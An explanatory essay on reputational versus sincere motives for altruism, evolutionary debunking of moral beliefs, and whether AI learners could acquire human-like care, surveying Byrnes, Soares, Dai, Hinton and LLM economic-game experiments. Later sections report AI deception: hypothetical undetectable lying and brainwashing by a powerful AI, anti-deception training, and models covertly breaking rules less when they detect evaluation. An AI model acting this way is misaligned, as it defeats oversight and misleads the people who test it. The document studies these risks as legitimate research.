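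Suppose a woman passed all these tests: she gives the same amount whether or not anyone could know, with or without an excuse not to, and keeps giving in a city where she has no friends to impress. It would be more accurate to say that her motive has a reputational function than that she has a reputational motive. She wants other people to be well, even if this desire spread because it made her ancestors popular.

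A habit of helping is a harder case, because it may persist when nobody is watching and still fade over several years in which a good reputation brings no benefit. If a person's habit faded in this way, reputation would explain why she had kept it as well as how she acquired it, though it would still not be her aim on any particular occasion.

### Is a motive with this origin insincere?

Whether someone is sincere depends on what she wants and whether she misrepresents it. A pianist may have started practising because her parents wanted to impress the neighbours, but may now play for hours when nobody can hear. It would be odd to call her love of music fake because of how it began.

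A self-deceiver, by contrast, sincerely says that she only wants to help, but she is wrong, because her help still depends on what it does for her reputation. Her friends have good reason to mind, since she may lose interest when there is nobody left to impress. They should worry about how the motive works now, and they can learn more about that from how she treats people who can do nothing for her than from any theory about her ancestors.

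### Are moral beliefs with this origin unjustified?

A reputational origin might also cast doubt on what people believe. The philosopher Richard Joyce explains morality by reciprocity in *Is human morality innate?*, but concedes that group selection may have played the larger part. His sceptical argument, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), works with either explanation. He imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that your belief came from such a pill, you would have to stop relying on it until you found independent evidence, because the pill would have given you the belief whoever had won.

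Joyce thinks our moral beliefs are in a similar position. People who believed that cheating was wrong made better partners, so the belief spread. This explanation works equally well whether or not cheating really is wrong. Beliefs about predators are different, because believing that a lion is near helps people survive only if lions are often near when they believe it. Joyce concludes that we have no justification for our moral beliefs unless we can find independent support for them, though he does not conclude that they are false.

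The usual reply is that a belief's origin is separate from its content. The belief that cruelty is wrong is about cruelty and its victims, not about anyone's reputation. A chemist may have gone into research to become famous, but her results depend on her measurements. People can likewise examine a moral belief by asking whether it is consistent with their other beliefs, whether it relies on false claims about the world, and whether they would accept it in the other person's place. Joyce can answer that the chemist's desire for fame does not affect her instruments, whereas people test moral beliefs against other moral beliefs, which may all have the same unreliable origin.

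The philosopher Katia Vavova objects that this answer proves too little. To show that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken, a sceptic has to compare them with what is really right and wrong. If we have to set aside every moral belief, we have nothing to compare them with, and so no particular reason to think that evolution gave us false ones. Joyce needs only the weaker claim that we have no reason to think evolution led us to the truth. Whether that is enough to undermine a belief is a disputed question about knowledge in general, which research on helping cannot answer.

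If our sense of fairness evolved through concern for reputation, the details could affect whether we should trust it. If Baumard and his colleagues are right, people who took more than their share lost partners, so selection favoured a sense of what other people could reasonably accept. Some philosophers think that this is roughly what fairness is. If they are right too, our beliefs about fairness evolved in response to fairness itself, just as our beliefs about lions evolved in response to lions. A sceptic will object that this argument assumes a moral theory in order to defend morality. It does, but it is hard to see how anyone could defend a moral belief without assuming something about what morality is.

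Concern for reputation gives more reason to doubt other beliefs. Partners reward loyalty and visible sacrifice, so people may value both more than the good they do would justify. Someone sure that volunteering in person is nobler than quietly sending money has particular reason to reconsider, because she would probably feel sure even if the money did far more good.

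## Would a learning system come to care about others as humans do?

Whatever the origin of our moral beliefs, most people grow up to care about at least some others, and learning plays a part in this. This interests artificial intelligence (AI) researchers because they build systems that learn and want those systems to care about people.

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. The system tries something, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and the system becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Programmers choose the reward function, but they don't directly choose the goals the system ends up with. Brains may work in a similar way. No one has to teach a child to like food when she is hungry or to dislike being burned, and much of what she later wants may grow out of such experiences. If so, humans are the best-studied example of a learner that often ends up caring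 about others.

### Human values as evidence

In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that AI researchers had neglected this example. Pessimists often compared training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, yet people use contraception, so to the pessimists training seemed an unreliable way to produce an intended goal. Turner and Pope thought a single human life was a more useful comparison. On their view, genes supply fairly simple rewards, and people develop their values from these through learning.

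Suppose a toddler enjoys company and likes being smiled at. She hands her father a peg, he smiles, and she becomes more likely to hand him things. As she learns more about people, she starts to notice what he needs, because this helps her predict when handing him something will please him. Eventually she may want him to have what he needs even when he doesn't smile. If care develops like this, engineers could study how it happens instead of repeating human evolution. Supporters of this approach compare it to how the Wright brothers learned from birds without breeding them.

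The evidence on children supports part of this argument. Toddlers help before there is good evidence that they manage their reputations, and encouragement makes the youngest ones more helpful. But no experiment has shown that the rewards behind their helping are simple. Research on siblings suggests that some of what we inherit is quite specific, since people seem to treat seeing their mother care for a newborn as a sign that the baby is their sibling, without having learned to.

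The billions of people who care about others are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all have much the same kind of brain. Chimpanzees learn from rewards and grow up in groups too, yet in Silk's experiment they showed no interest in whether a neighbour got food. So growing up among others is not enough to make a learner care about them as humans do, and an engineer would still have to find out what else is needed.

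### Is kindness a historical accident?

Nate Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, doubts that an AI would learn kindness from similar training. Among our ancestors, he argues, kind people had more children, presumably because they found it easier to form alliances and gain trust. But an AI could gain trust in other ways, such as building up a record of honesty, letting others inspect its reasoning, or merging with a potential ally. Training that rewards trustworthy behaviour might therefore produce one of these instead of care.

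Even an AI that adopted some of other people's goals could differ from us in how much weight it gave them, how patient it was and which kinds of cheating it noticed. Soares argues that power corrupts people in ways we have learned to expect, but might corrupt an AI in ways nobody had thought to guard against.

He also suspects that empathy depends on a quirk of the human brain. People may use the same machinery to understand other minds as they use for their own, so they easily feel pain when they imagine someone else's. An AI that represents humans quite differently from itself could have the same experiences a child has and still not develop empathy.

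Soares's last argument concerns an AI that reflects on its own behavior and notices that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A human with a similar inconsistency might resolve it by becoming kinder to people out of sight, but the AI might resolve it by giving up kindness altogether.

Other sceptics point to kin selection. Our ancestors probably spent much of their time among relatives, but an AI shares no genes with us.

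Good evidence supports the idea that human kindness depended on particular conditions. In Zefferman's simulations, one-off cooperation nearly disappeared when agents could make amends after a refusal. Among primates, generosity seems to go with shared childcare. Baumard and his colleagues argue that sincerity is the most efficient way to seem moral, but their argument also relies on human weaknesses, such as misjudging the risk of discovery. An AI that judged this risk well would risk less by pretending.

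But these findings are about how kindness arose. Engineers who knew which features of the brain make people care may be able to copy them without repeating the selection among relatives that produced them. Little human evidence bears on Soares's point about reflection. Giving people a few more seconds to think hardly changes their generosity, but an AI might examine its goals for much longer and be able to rewrite them.

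### Sympathy Reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also writes about neuroscience, agrees with Turner and Pope that the human example is worth studying, but he thinks ordinary rewards and learning would not be enough to reproduce it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he distinguishes brain areas that learn during a person's life, such as the cortex, from areas that genes specify in detail, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second group contains innate drives, which work like a reward function. He proposes that a small circuit there produces much of our concern for others, though nobody has yet identified the cells involved.

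*Social drives 1* (2025) describes one of the circuit's effects, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. It makes a person feel good when a friend, or someone she admires, seems happy, and bad when that person seems to be suffering. The effect is stronger for people who seem important to her, and it reverses for enemies. Thoughts alone can trigger it. Byrnes compares this to fear of spiders, which doesn't go away when people close their eyes.

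According to Byrnes, whatever a person has in mind just before a reward can become something she wants for its own sake. She could therefore learn from Sympathy Reward to want her friend's happiness for its own sake, which would make her a psychological altruist. However, Byrnes thinks she would soon lose a desire that stopped predicting rewards.

The same reward also gives people a reason to avoid those who are suffering. They can look away, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or hardly a person, or persuade themselves that she is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that they enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate, that anxiety holds their attention, and that love and other social drives may also contribute.

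Several findings fit this account. According to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, the research on toddlers' pupils means that the end of suffering is itself rewarding, whoever brings it about. Adults pay to leave dictator games and go out when they expect a fundraiser. The Elaine experiments are harder to explain, because most students who felt empathy helped even though they could have left. Byrnes's theory can explain this if those students had already learned to want other people's welfare and were not just looking for the quickest relief. But neither these experiments nor the toddler research shows that there is a special circuit.

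Byrnes would not want a powerful AI to have Sympathy Reward alone. If it cared only about how people felt, it might keep everyone permanently drugged. Most people don't want to do this to each other, and he thinks a second kind of reward is much of the reason.

### Approval Reward

Approval Reward comes from the same proposed circuit, but operates when the other person is thinking about you. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) gives the example of talking to someone called Zoe. If Zoe seems pleased while she is paying attention to you, you feel good, so you come to want her to like you and what you do. Imagining her reaction has a similar but weaker effect. Byrnes thinks this happens thousands of times a day and leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms.

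It also leads to pride. Byrnes argues that someone saving to buy a car in three months already feels good about saving, because she can tell her friends about her plan or imagine telling them, even though she may seem to be accepting hardship now for a later benefit. In the same way, people may take pride in being honest when nobody is there to notice.

Byrnes doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce this kind of pride. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever he noticed a robot following the rules, he would teach it to want to be noticed following the rules. The button responds only to what the programmer sees, while Approval Reward also responds to a person's private thoughts, including what she imagines her friends would think of her plans.

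This makes Approval Reward hard to test. Like Storr's theory of status, it can explain both public and anonymous generosity, so experiments with sealed envelopes can't refute it. The evidence on children is also ambiguous, since a toddler could enjoy approval long before she knows how to get it.

A rival explanation is that people follow norms because they have the kind of norm psychology that Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes. If that psychology doesn't depend on approval, an AI with Approval Reward would still lack part of what makes people moral.

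Punishment is particularly hard for Byrnes to explain. Punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take punishment as a sign that someone values honesty, so he needs to say how they came to see it that way. He suggests that anger first arises from ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters wanting different dinners. People notice that others get angry about things they dislike, and start to treat anger as a sign of a person's values. Someone can then show that she values honesty by getting angry at a liar. This is plausible, but Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out the first step in detail.

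### Why genes could hardly specify "status"

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes argues that it would be very difficult for genes to make people want status. Suppose Rita says something about politics that implies you are stupid. To feel hurt, you have to understand who Rita is, what she said and what she meant by it. On Byrnes's view, you learned all of these concepts during your life. Genes can't connect the right brain cells to displeasure in advance, because which cells come to represent Rita or an insult is determined only as you learn.

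Learning can't solve the problem by itself either. To learn which events lower your status, your brain already needs a signal that you've lost status, and that signal is what we were trying to explain.

Byrnes's solution relies on an overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. When you realise that Rita is pleased, you use some of the same concepts as when you are pleased yourself, which produces a faint echo of pleasure. Innate circuits can detect this echo, as well as simple signs that a person is present, such as a face or a voice. Together, these could trigger a reward when someone feels good about you. After enough experience, you would want what we call status, even on an internet forum where nobody can see your face.

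The trick works because other people's feelings resemble our own. It wouldn't work for most abstract goals, which may be why people don't simply want as many descendants as possible.

Byrnes supports the claim that this drive is innate with everyday observations. Small children crave admiration even when it brings them no obvious benefit. Byrnes himself would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career. He also thinks that people everywhere want to be liked, but that the desire varies in strength and is almost absent in some psychopaths.

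These observations don't rule out learning. People everywhere could learn to value admiration because it is useful everywhere, and then go on wanting it when it isn't. The argument about genes also assumes that the cortex starts without ready-made concepts, and Byrnes concedes that a critic could reject this assumption. If he is right, programmers face a similar problem, since they can't simply tell an AI to care about people. But unlike evolution, they could look inside a trained system, find its concepts for human feelings and connect these to its rewards.

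### When nobody can catch the agent

People who seek approval usually live among others who could catch them behaving badly. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might have nothing to fear from being caught. Byrnes discusses this problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist worries that an AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it. He also questions what keeps Byrnes honest. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, which the pessimist says works only because getting caught is at least conceivable. A sufficiently powerful AI could plan lies that nobody could ever discover, and then it would have no reason to be honest. The pessimist concludes that approval might keep people of similar power in line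 but would not protect the weak from the strong.

The optimist replies that people also want to live up to the standards of those who can't reward them. For example, someone may ask herself what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of her. She can't gain anything by brainwashing the cartoon character, because it doesn't exist.

The pessimist suspects that such pride needs occasional contact with real approval and disapproval. People can lose their bearings in isolation or when they have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly humble while governing Singapore for three decades. He adds that even if humans need this contact, engineers might be able to design an AI that doesn't.

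He also questions whether fear of getting caught explains Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, but is happy to disagree with someone in public when he knows it will annoy them. This suggests that Byrnes cares more about being honest and correct than about pleasing people.

Byrnes concludes that such motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. He illustrates two routes with Bob, who becomes a proud wine expert. Bob may take up wine because his friends admire wine experts. Or he may love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then take pride in being like them.

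Byrnes thinks the first route would be risky for an AI. If it learned honesty by seeking a particular person's approval, it would probably learn to seem honest first, because seeming honest earns approval. He prefers the second route, in which an AI that hated being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in telling the truth. He admits that this route is convoluted and that he likes it partly because it describes himself.

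Experiments on people offer the optimist some support. Some players gave money even in double-blind games, and people who had learned to cooperate stayed generous when it no longer benefited them. But these experiments were short, and the players had spent their whole lives among people who could judge them. The results don't show whether kindness would last for decades in someone who never had to answer to anyone, so the pessimist's claim that it needs real approval in the long run remains untested.

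### What if human values are mostly about status?

Even an AI that cared about people and did what they wanted might produce a bad future if those people wanted the wrong things. In 2021, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AI researchers tend to assume that people are unsure what is right and want to work it out through careful thought. He thinks this is true of few people besides moral philosophers. Drawing on Storr, he suggested that most people get their moral beliefs by competing for status in their group.

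Such people might ask an AI to make them more moral but mean that they want to doubt their existing beliefs less. They might also use it to win status competitions. Part of Dai is more afraid of many futures in which AI faithfully serves human values than of one in which it wipes out all life.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, replied that people really value others' happiness, though they care about some people far more than others. She thinks status competition mainly affects the values people pretend to have. She proposed that a well-designed AI could at least give everyone a private utopia, as isolated from the others as they like.

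Dai objected that people might fill these worlds with imitations of their enemies to punish, or with people of low status to dominate. Kosoy answered that the AI would not copy existing people without their consent. She conceded that some people could still create others to dominate, but said she would prefer this to extinction.

They also disagreed about how good this outcome would be. Dai guessed that it might be halfway between extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. If the best future were worth a trillion times as much as extinction, the halfway point would be worth a million times as much as extinction but only a millionth as much as the best future. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible would be almost as disappointed as if everyone had died.

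Kosoy also described how an AI could settle conflicts. It would look for a bargain that gave everyone something better than death, which is what she expects if nobody builds a safe AI. But a celebrity whom millions of people hated might get a life only slightly better than death. She therefore suggested two rounds of bargaining. In the first, the AI would ignore what people want for each other's lives. The result would be the fallback for the second, which would take all their wishes into account, so hatred alone could not leave the celebrity worse off than the first bargain did.

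The evidence supports part of each position. Dai is right that moral beliefs often follow the local group, since children adopt its norms of sharing and communities can sustain customs as harmful as foot-binding. But his worry is less convincing if it depends on morality being almost entirely about status, because people who feel empathy help even in private, and societies around the world approve of similar kinds of cooperation.

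Kosoy's claim that concern for others is real but unequal fits the research on empathy and social discounting well. This inequality might matter less if AI let people help others with almost no sacrifice, because people everywhere readily do small favours. But she also suggested that people's values are largely genetic and unchangeable. That is hard to reconcile with the way children's sharing diverges between societies. If people's values depend partly on those around them, what they want from an AI will depend on who influenced them first. This makes Dai's concern more serious, even if Storr is wrong about status.

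### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He argued that a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He did not know how to build such instincts, but thought researchers should try to find out.

The proposal assumes that parental care can extend beyond a parent's own children. In Scientific American's *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side*, the psychologist Paul Gilbert similarly says that human parents evolved ways to notice an infant's distress and work out what to do about it, and that people later came to use the same abilities to care for friends and strangers. The link between shared childcare and generosity in primates is weak evidence for this idea.

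Evidence on parents gives more reason for caution. People favour their close relatives over everyone else, so an AI with a mother's instincts might care intensely about a few people and little about the rest. Its care would also depend on how it recognised its "children", and innate rules for recognising family can be crude. A gosling follows the first suitable object it sees in the first few hours after hatching, which is nearly always its mother but can be a boot. An AI could likewise become attached to the wrong thing, or stop caring about people who no longer matched its idea of a child.

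A baby also has only limited control over its mother. She responds to its cries, but she decides what it eats and where it sleeps, and may overrule it for its own good. Adults might not want an AI to treat them this way. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to Hinton's framing of the problem and argued that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. Good parents want their children to become independent, but humans would never catch up with a superintelligent AI. Parental love is among the best evidence that one being can care deeply about another, but it is a poor model of how a stronger adult should treat a weaker one.

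### Copying people without having their drives

Turner, Pope and Byrnes all draw on how people learn. But large language models, which power most AI chatbots, first learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote. They can learn what a sympathetic friend would say without having a reward that depends on anyone's feelings, and this is the main reason to be cautious in comparing them with humans. A child who comforts her brother may do so because his crying upsets her, while a language model can produce the same words because people often write them in such situations.

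Byrnes accepts that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, and attributes this to imitation. He doesn't take a side between optimists, who see this behaviour as a sign that developers can make AI safe, and pessimists, who think it is fake or fragile and will break down as the models become more powerful. He is more confident that AI that learns mainly from rewards will have nothing like Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately build it in.

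Imitation also makes it harder to use tests designed for people. If a person gives more when someone is watching, she probably cares about her reputation. A language model might give more in a story about an observed donor because it is imitating what people do, and it might give anonymously for the same reason. Its answers could match those of a caring person or a status-seeker without revealing what, if anything, it was trying to achieve. Developers usually train these models further with rewards, which may change their behaviour in ways that imitation does not explain.

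Imitation might still lead to care. Children copy the norms around them and often come to value them, but they already have feelings about other people when they start. To find out whether copying is enough by itself, we would need to study people who learned the norms without ever having those feelings. Psychopaths may come closest, and many of them know what a kind person would do.

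## What social motives have artificial learners acquired so far?

Researchers can build a learning system that has no feelings for others, then add one social reward at a time and watch what changes, which is impossible with a child. They did this first with simple agents in video games. More recent experiments use language models, whose motives are much harder to establish.

### Apples and a dirty river

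In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tested learning agents in two games. In Cleanup, five agents score a point for each apple they collect in an orchard. Waste builds up in a nearby river, and apples stop growing if there is too much of it. Any agent can leave the orchard to clean the river, but it earns nothing while doing so. This is a public goods game in which agents must learn by trial and error how to contribute. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back where agents have picked them all, so the group does best if everyone shows restraint. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

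Agents that learned only from their own scores did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave some agents the dislike of unequal outcomes that Fehr and Schmidt had proposed for people:

u = r − αB − βA

Here r is the agent's reward from the game. B is the average amount by which other agents' recent earnings exceed the agent's own, and A is the average amount by which they fall short. The researchers describe the two penalties as simple models of envy and guilt. If β is 0.05 and an agent has recently collected 10 apples while each of the others has collected 2, the agent loses 0.4 points at every step until the gap narrows.

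Which penalty worked depended on the game. In Cleanup, the guilt-like penalty led groups to a solution in which two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river, while the envy-like penalty did not help. In Harvest, the guilt-like penalty helped only a little, but a single agent with the envy-like penalty could keep the whole group from overpicking, because it learned to fine agents that took too much. These fines wasted a lot of the group's points. Selfish agents could exploit agents with the guilt-like penalty, so that penalty worked only if most of the group had it.

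The researchers also built a version of the dictator game in which an agent could press a button to send all its uneaten apples to another agent. Agents with the guilt-like penalty pressed it significantly more often than selfish agents did, although this could only lower their scores. The penalty behind this apparent generosity depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it would shrink just as much if the agent lost points as if the other agent gained them.

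### Letting the reward evolve

Those agents disliked inequality because the researchers had made them that way. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used a simulated form of natural selection to shape the social reward instead. A small neural network turned all the players' scores into an additional reward, from which an agent learned while it played. The program then copied successful networks with small random changes. The researchers varied how they measured success and who played together, with these results in Cleanup:

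| What the program selected reward networks for | Who played together | Group's score |
|---|---|---|
| No reward networks | Random agents | Close to zero |
| No reward networks | Similarly cooperative agents | No better |
| The agent's own score | Random agents | No better |
| The agent's own score | Similarly cooperative agents | Very high |
| The whole group's score | Random agents | About as high |

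When similarly cooperative agents played together, they mostly benefited each other, which fits the theory that helping spreads only if enough of its benefits go to others with the same tendency. When the program selected for the group's score, all five players in a game shared one reward network, which resembles competition between groups.

In Cleanup, the successful networks seem to have made other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves, much like Byrnes's Sympathy Reward. Harvest apparently needed a more complicated reward. But the agents knew exactly how well everyone else was doing, whereas people have to infer this from smiles, frowns and words. The researchers had also decided in advance that the additional reward would depend on how well the agents were doing, so evolution only had to find the formula.

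### A reward for reputation

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, had 120 agents and 120 people play the game Cleanup in groups of five. The agents received a penalty for cleaning less than their group's average, and a penalty about a fifteenth as large for cleaning more. In some rounds, but not others, players could tell each other apart and see how much each had cleaned. Both agents and people cleaned more, and groups earned more, when players were identifiable.

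For the agents, this was almost inevitable, because the anonymous version scrambled the information their penalty depended on. Agents and people also both took turns cleaning the river instead of dividing it into territories, which is more impressive because the reward had no term for taking turns.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) returned to this experiment and compared it with other work on Cleanup. Agents had also learned to cooperate when they were penalised for inequality, rewarded for matching how cooperative others were, or rewarded for influencing what others did next. None of these incentives depends on identifying individuals, so these agents should cooperate just as much when they are anonymous. People cooperated less when anonymous, which favours reputation as an explanation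 of their behaviour. The researchers accept that another mechanism might produce the same pattern.

They also warn against reading their agents' extra reward as a pure taste for altruism. It was always a penalty, and by the end of training it was small compared with the reward from apples. It mainly led the agents to try cleaning, which then brought the group more apples. So even though the researchers wrote the reward themselves, it is hard to say whether the trained agents cleaned for the sake of their reputation.

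Tracking reputations may not be enough to produce cooperation without such a reward. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a reputation system alone did not lead learning agents to cooperate, but could when combined with additional rewards. Nowak's condition for indirect reciprocity specifies when cooperators do better than defectors, but agents that learn from scratch have to discover cooperation first.

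### Language models as dictators

A language model doesn't need to discover sharing by trial and error, because it has already learned from a vast amount of text about people who share. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight models play the dictator game and collected up to 100 replies from each model in each version. Most models typically gave away half the money, far more than people usually do. When models didn't split the money equally, they tended to give away more than half, except for a Qwen model that was more often selfish.

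We can't yet conclude that language models are kinder than people. A model can't spend the money, so it loses nothing by sharing it, and it may have learned that an equal split is the safe answer. Some models' choices also depended on details that should not matter to someone who cares about the recipient. Several became more generous when given the long sets of standing instructions that companies write for their chatbots. A Gemini model gave away far more when the researchers wrote the currency as "BTC" than when they wrote "Bitcoin".

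Emotional cues can also change how much models give. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering gave more after researchers induced something like sadness, a shift in the same direction as in people. The models may have learned this pattern from text about sad people. Other models responded less consistently.

Models that reason can be less cooperative when the group's interest conflicts with their own. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that they become free-riders in public goods games. They may free-ride because they are less confused about the game than many human players. We would need to know how the model interpreted its goal before calling it selfish.

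### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers can alter a model's internal activity and see whether it gives more, which is much harder to do with a person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. The model gave away 46.4% of the money with neutral instructions, 49.1% when told it was a generous decision maker and 22.1% when told it was a selfish one.

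The researchers compared the model's internal activity under the last two instructions and looked for "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then returned to neutral instructions and pushed the activity in the generous or the selfish direction. The push also changed the model's behaviour in games they had not used to find the features. In the trust game, a player decides how much to invest with a partner, who may or may not return some of the gains. The model invested 16.4% of its money on average without a push, 43.2% with the generous push and 2.8% with the selfish one. Its answers to three short arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the push was not simply raising or lowering every number.

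Features associated with words such as "equal" and "zero" had a substantial effect on giving, while those associated with emotional words had little. This looks more like a rule for dividing money than like sympathy, although Zhang and colleagues caution that their labels do not show that the model works like a human mind. They also found the features by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so the features may represent the character it was told to play rather than its own preference.

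### What models say about themselves

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) asked 24 models to rate their own altruism on a questionnaire and then to choose between a selfish and an unselfish option in 17 situations. Converted to percentages, their ratings averaged 77.5%, but they chose the unselfish option only 65.6% of the time. Grok 4 Fast, which had the largest gap, rated itself at 89% but chose the unselfish option 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself at 81% and chose the unselfish option 85% of the time.

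The two percentages measure different things, although Andric calls the difference between them a "virtue signaling gap". Strong agreement with statements about being helpful is not a prediction that a model will choose the unselfish option in any particular share of cases. Some of the choices were also extreme, such as keeping all of $100 or donating all of it. In another, the options were to wait for help or swim out to a drowning stranger, and a cautious adviser might recommend waiting. When Andric offered a balanced option in a pilot study, every model chose it every time.

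The instructions also asked models to advise a friend, so they were recommending sacrifices for someone else to make. Models that rated themselves as more altruistic did not reliably make more unselfish choices, which is a reason not to rely on models' descriptions of themselves. However, with only 24 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### Reputation among language models

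Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether groups of language models would develop indirect reciprocity. Twelve agents running on the same model started with 10 units each. In each round, a donor could give any amount, and the recipient received double. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could not repay its donor directly. The donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the recipient's partner in that turn had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survived, and six new agents received the survivors' strategies as advice. This continued for ten generations.

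Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five runs with GPT-4o, and it rose and then collapsed in several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The first generation's generosity seemed to matter. In the three successful Claude runs, that generation gave away at least 50% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. The Claude agents did better when they had the option to pay to reduce a recipient's wealth, although they hardly ever used it. The Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

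Every agent had instructions to maximise its own units, so cooperation was a way to accumulate more of them, and the experiment did not measure whether the models cared about each other. It shows that some models can develop a working reputation system without anyone programming one, while others given the same instructions fail. These models date from 2024, so the ranking may not apply to current ones.

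*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) later added gossip by letting self-interested agents talk publicly about each other in a similar game. According to the summary in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), gossip can sustain cooperation if agents read each other's messages before deciding what to do.

### Bringing self and other closer together

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes an attempt to give language models the overlap between self and other that Soares thinks human empathy depends on. The researchers gave a model one sentence about itself and a matching one about someone else, measured how much its internal activity differed between them, and then adjusted the model to reduce the difference. They tested three models in a written scenario with an opportunity to deceive someone, and deceptive answers became much less common after this training.

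This result is promising for honesty but is weak evidence of anything like concern for others. To deceive someone, a model has to distinguish its own information from what that person knows. Training that blurs this distinction could make the model worse at deception without making it care about the person. A test of concern would have to check, as Batson did with people, whether models still help when they could easily avoid the problem.

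### When a model recognises the test

Like the people at the Las Vegas bus stops, language models can behave differently when they don't think they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they believed they were being evaluated. In one experimental training run, the rate at which a model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Tests may therefore make a model look better behaved than it is in ordinary use, and the problem could grow as models get better at recognising tests.

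Dictator games are particularly easy for models to recognise because their training text describes the game and its usual results. Researchers also can't credibly promise a model the privacy that a sealed envelope gives a human participant, since they can record everything the model writes. They can disguise the test, but a model that behaves well may have recognised it anyway. It may also be following a rule, or imitating an honest person who thinks nobody is watching.

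*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows how much we have to assume to infer motives from behaviour. Its method gives each agent a number: 1 if the agent values others' welfare as much as its own, 0 if it ignores others, and negative if it wants to harm them. The method assumes that agents are good at getting what they want, know what rewards the others, and are equally altruistic towards everyone. People clearly violate the last assumption. A language model whose generosity depends on how the researchers abbreviate "Bitcoin" may have no stable number to estimate. The method also can't distinguish a model that shares out of concern from one that shares to pass a test if both make the same choices.

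Researchers have one advantage with models, because they can repeat a choice thousands of times and change a single detail, such as whether the recipient needs the money or whether the situation looks like a test. This could reveal what a model's generosity depends on, but it would not show that the model has a motive. Batson could assume that his participants wanted something and only had to find out what, whereas it is not clear that a language model playing a dictator game wants anything.
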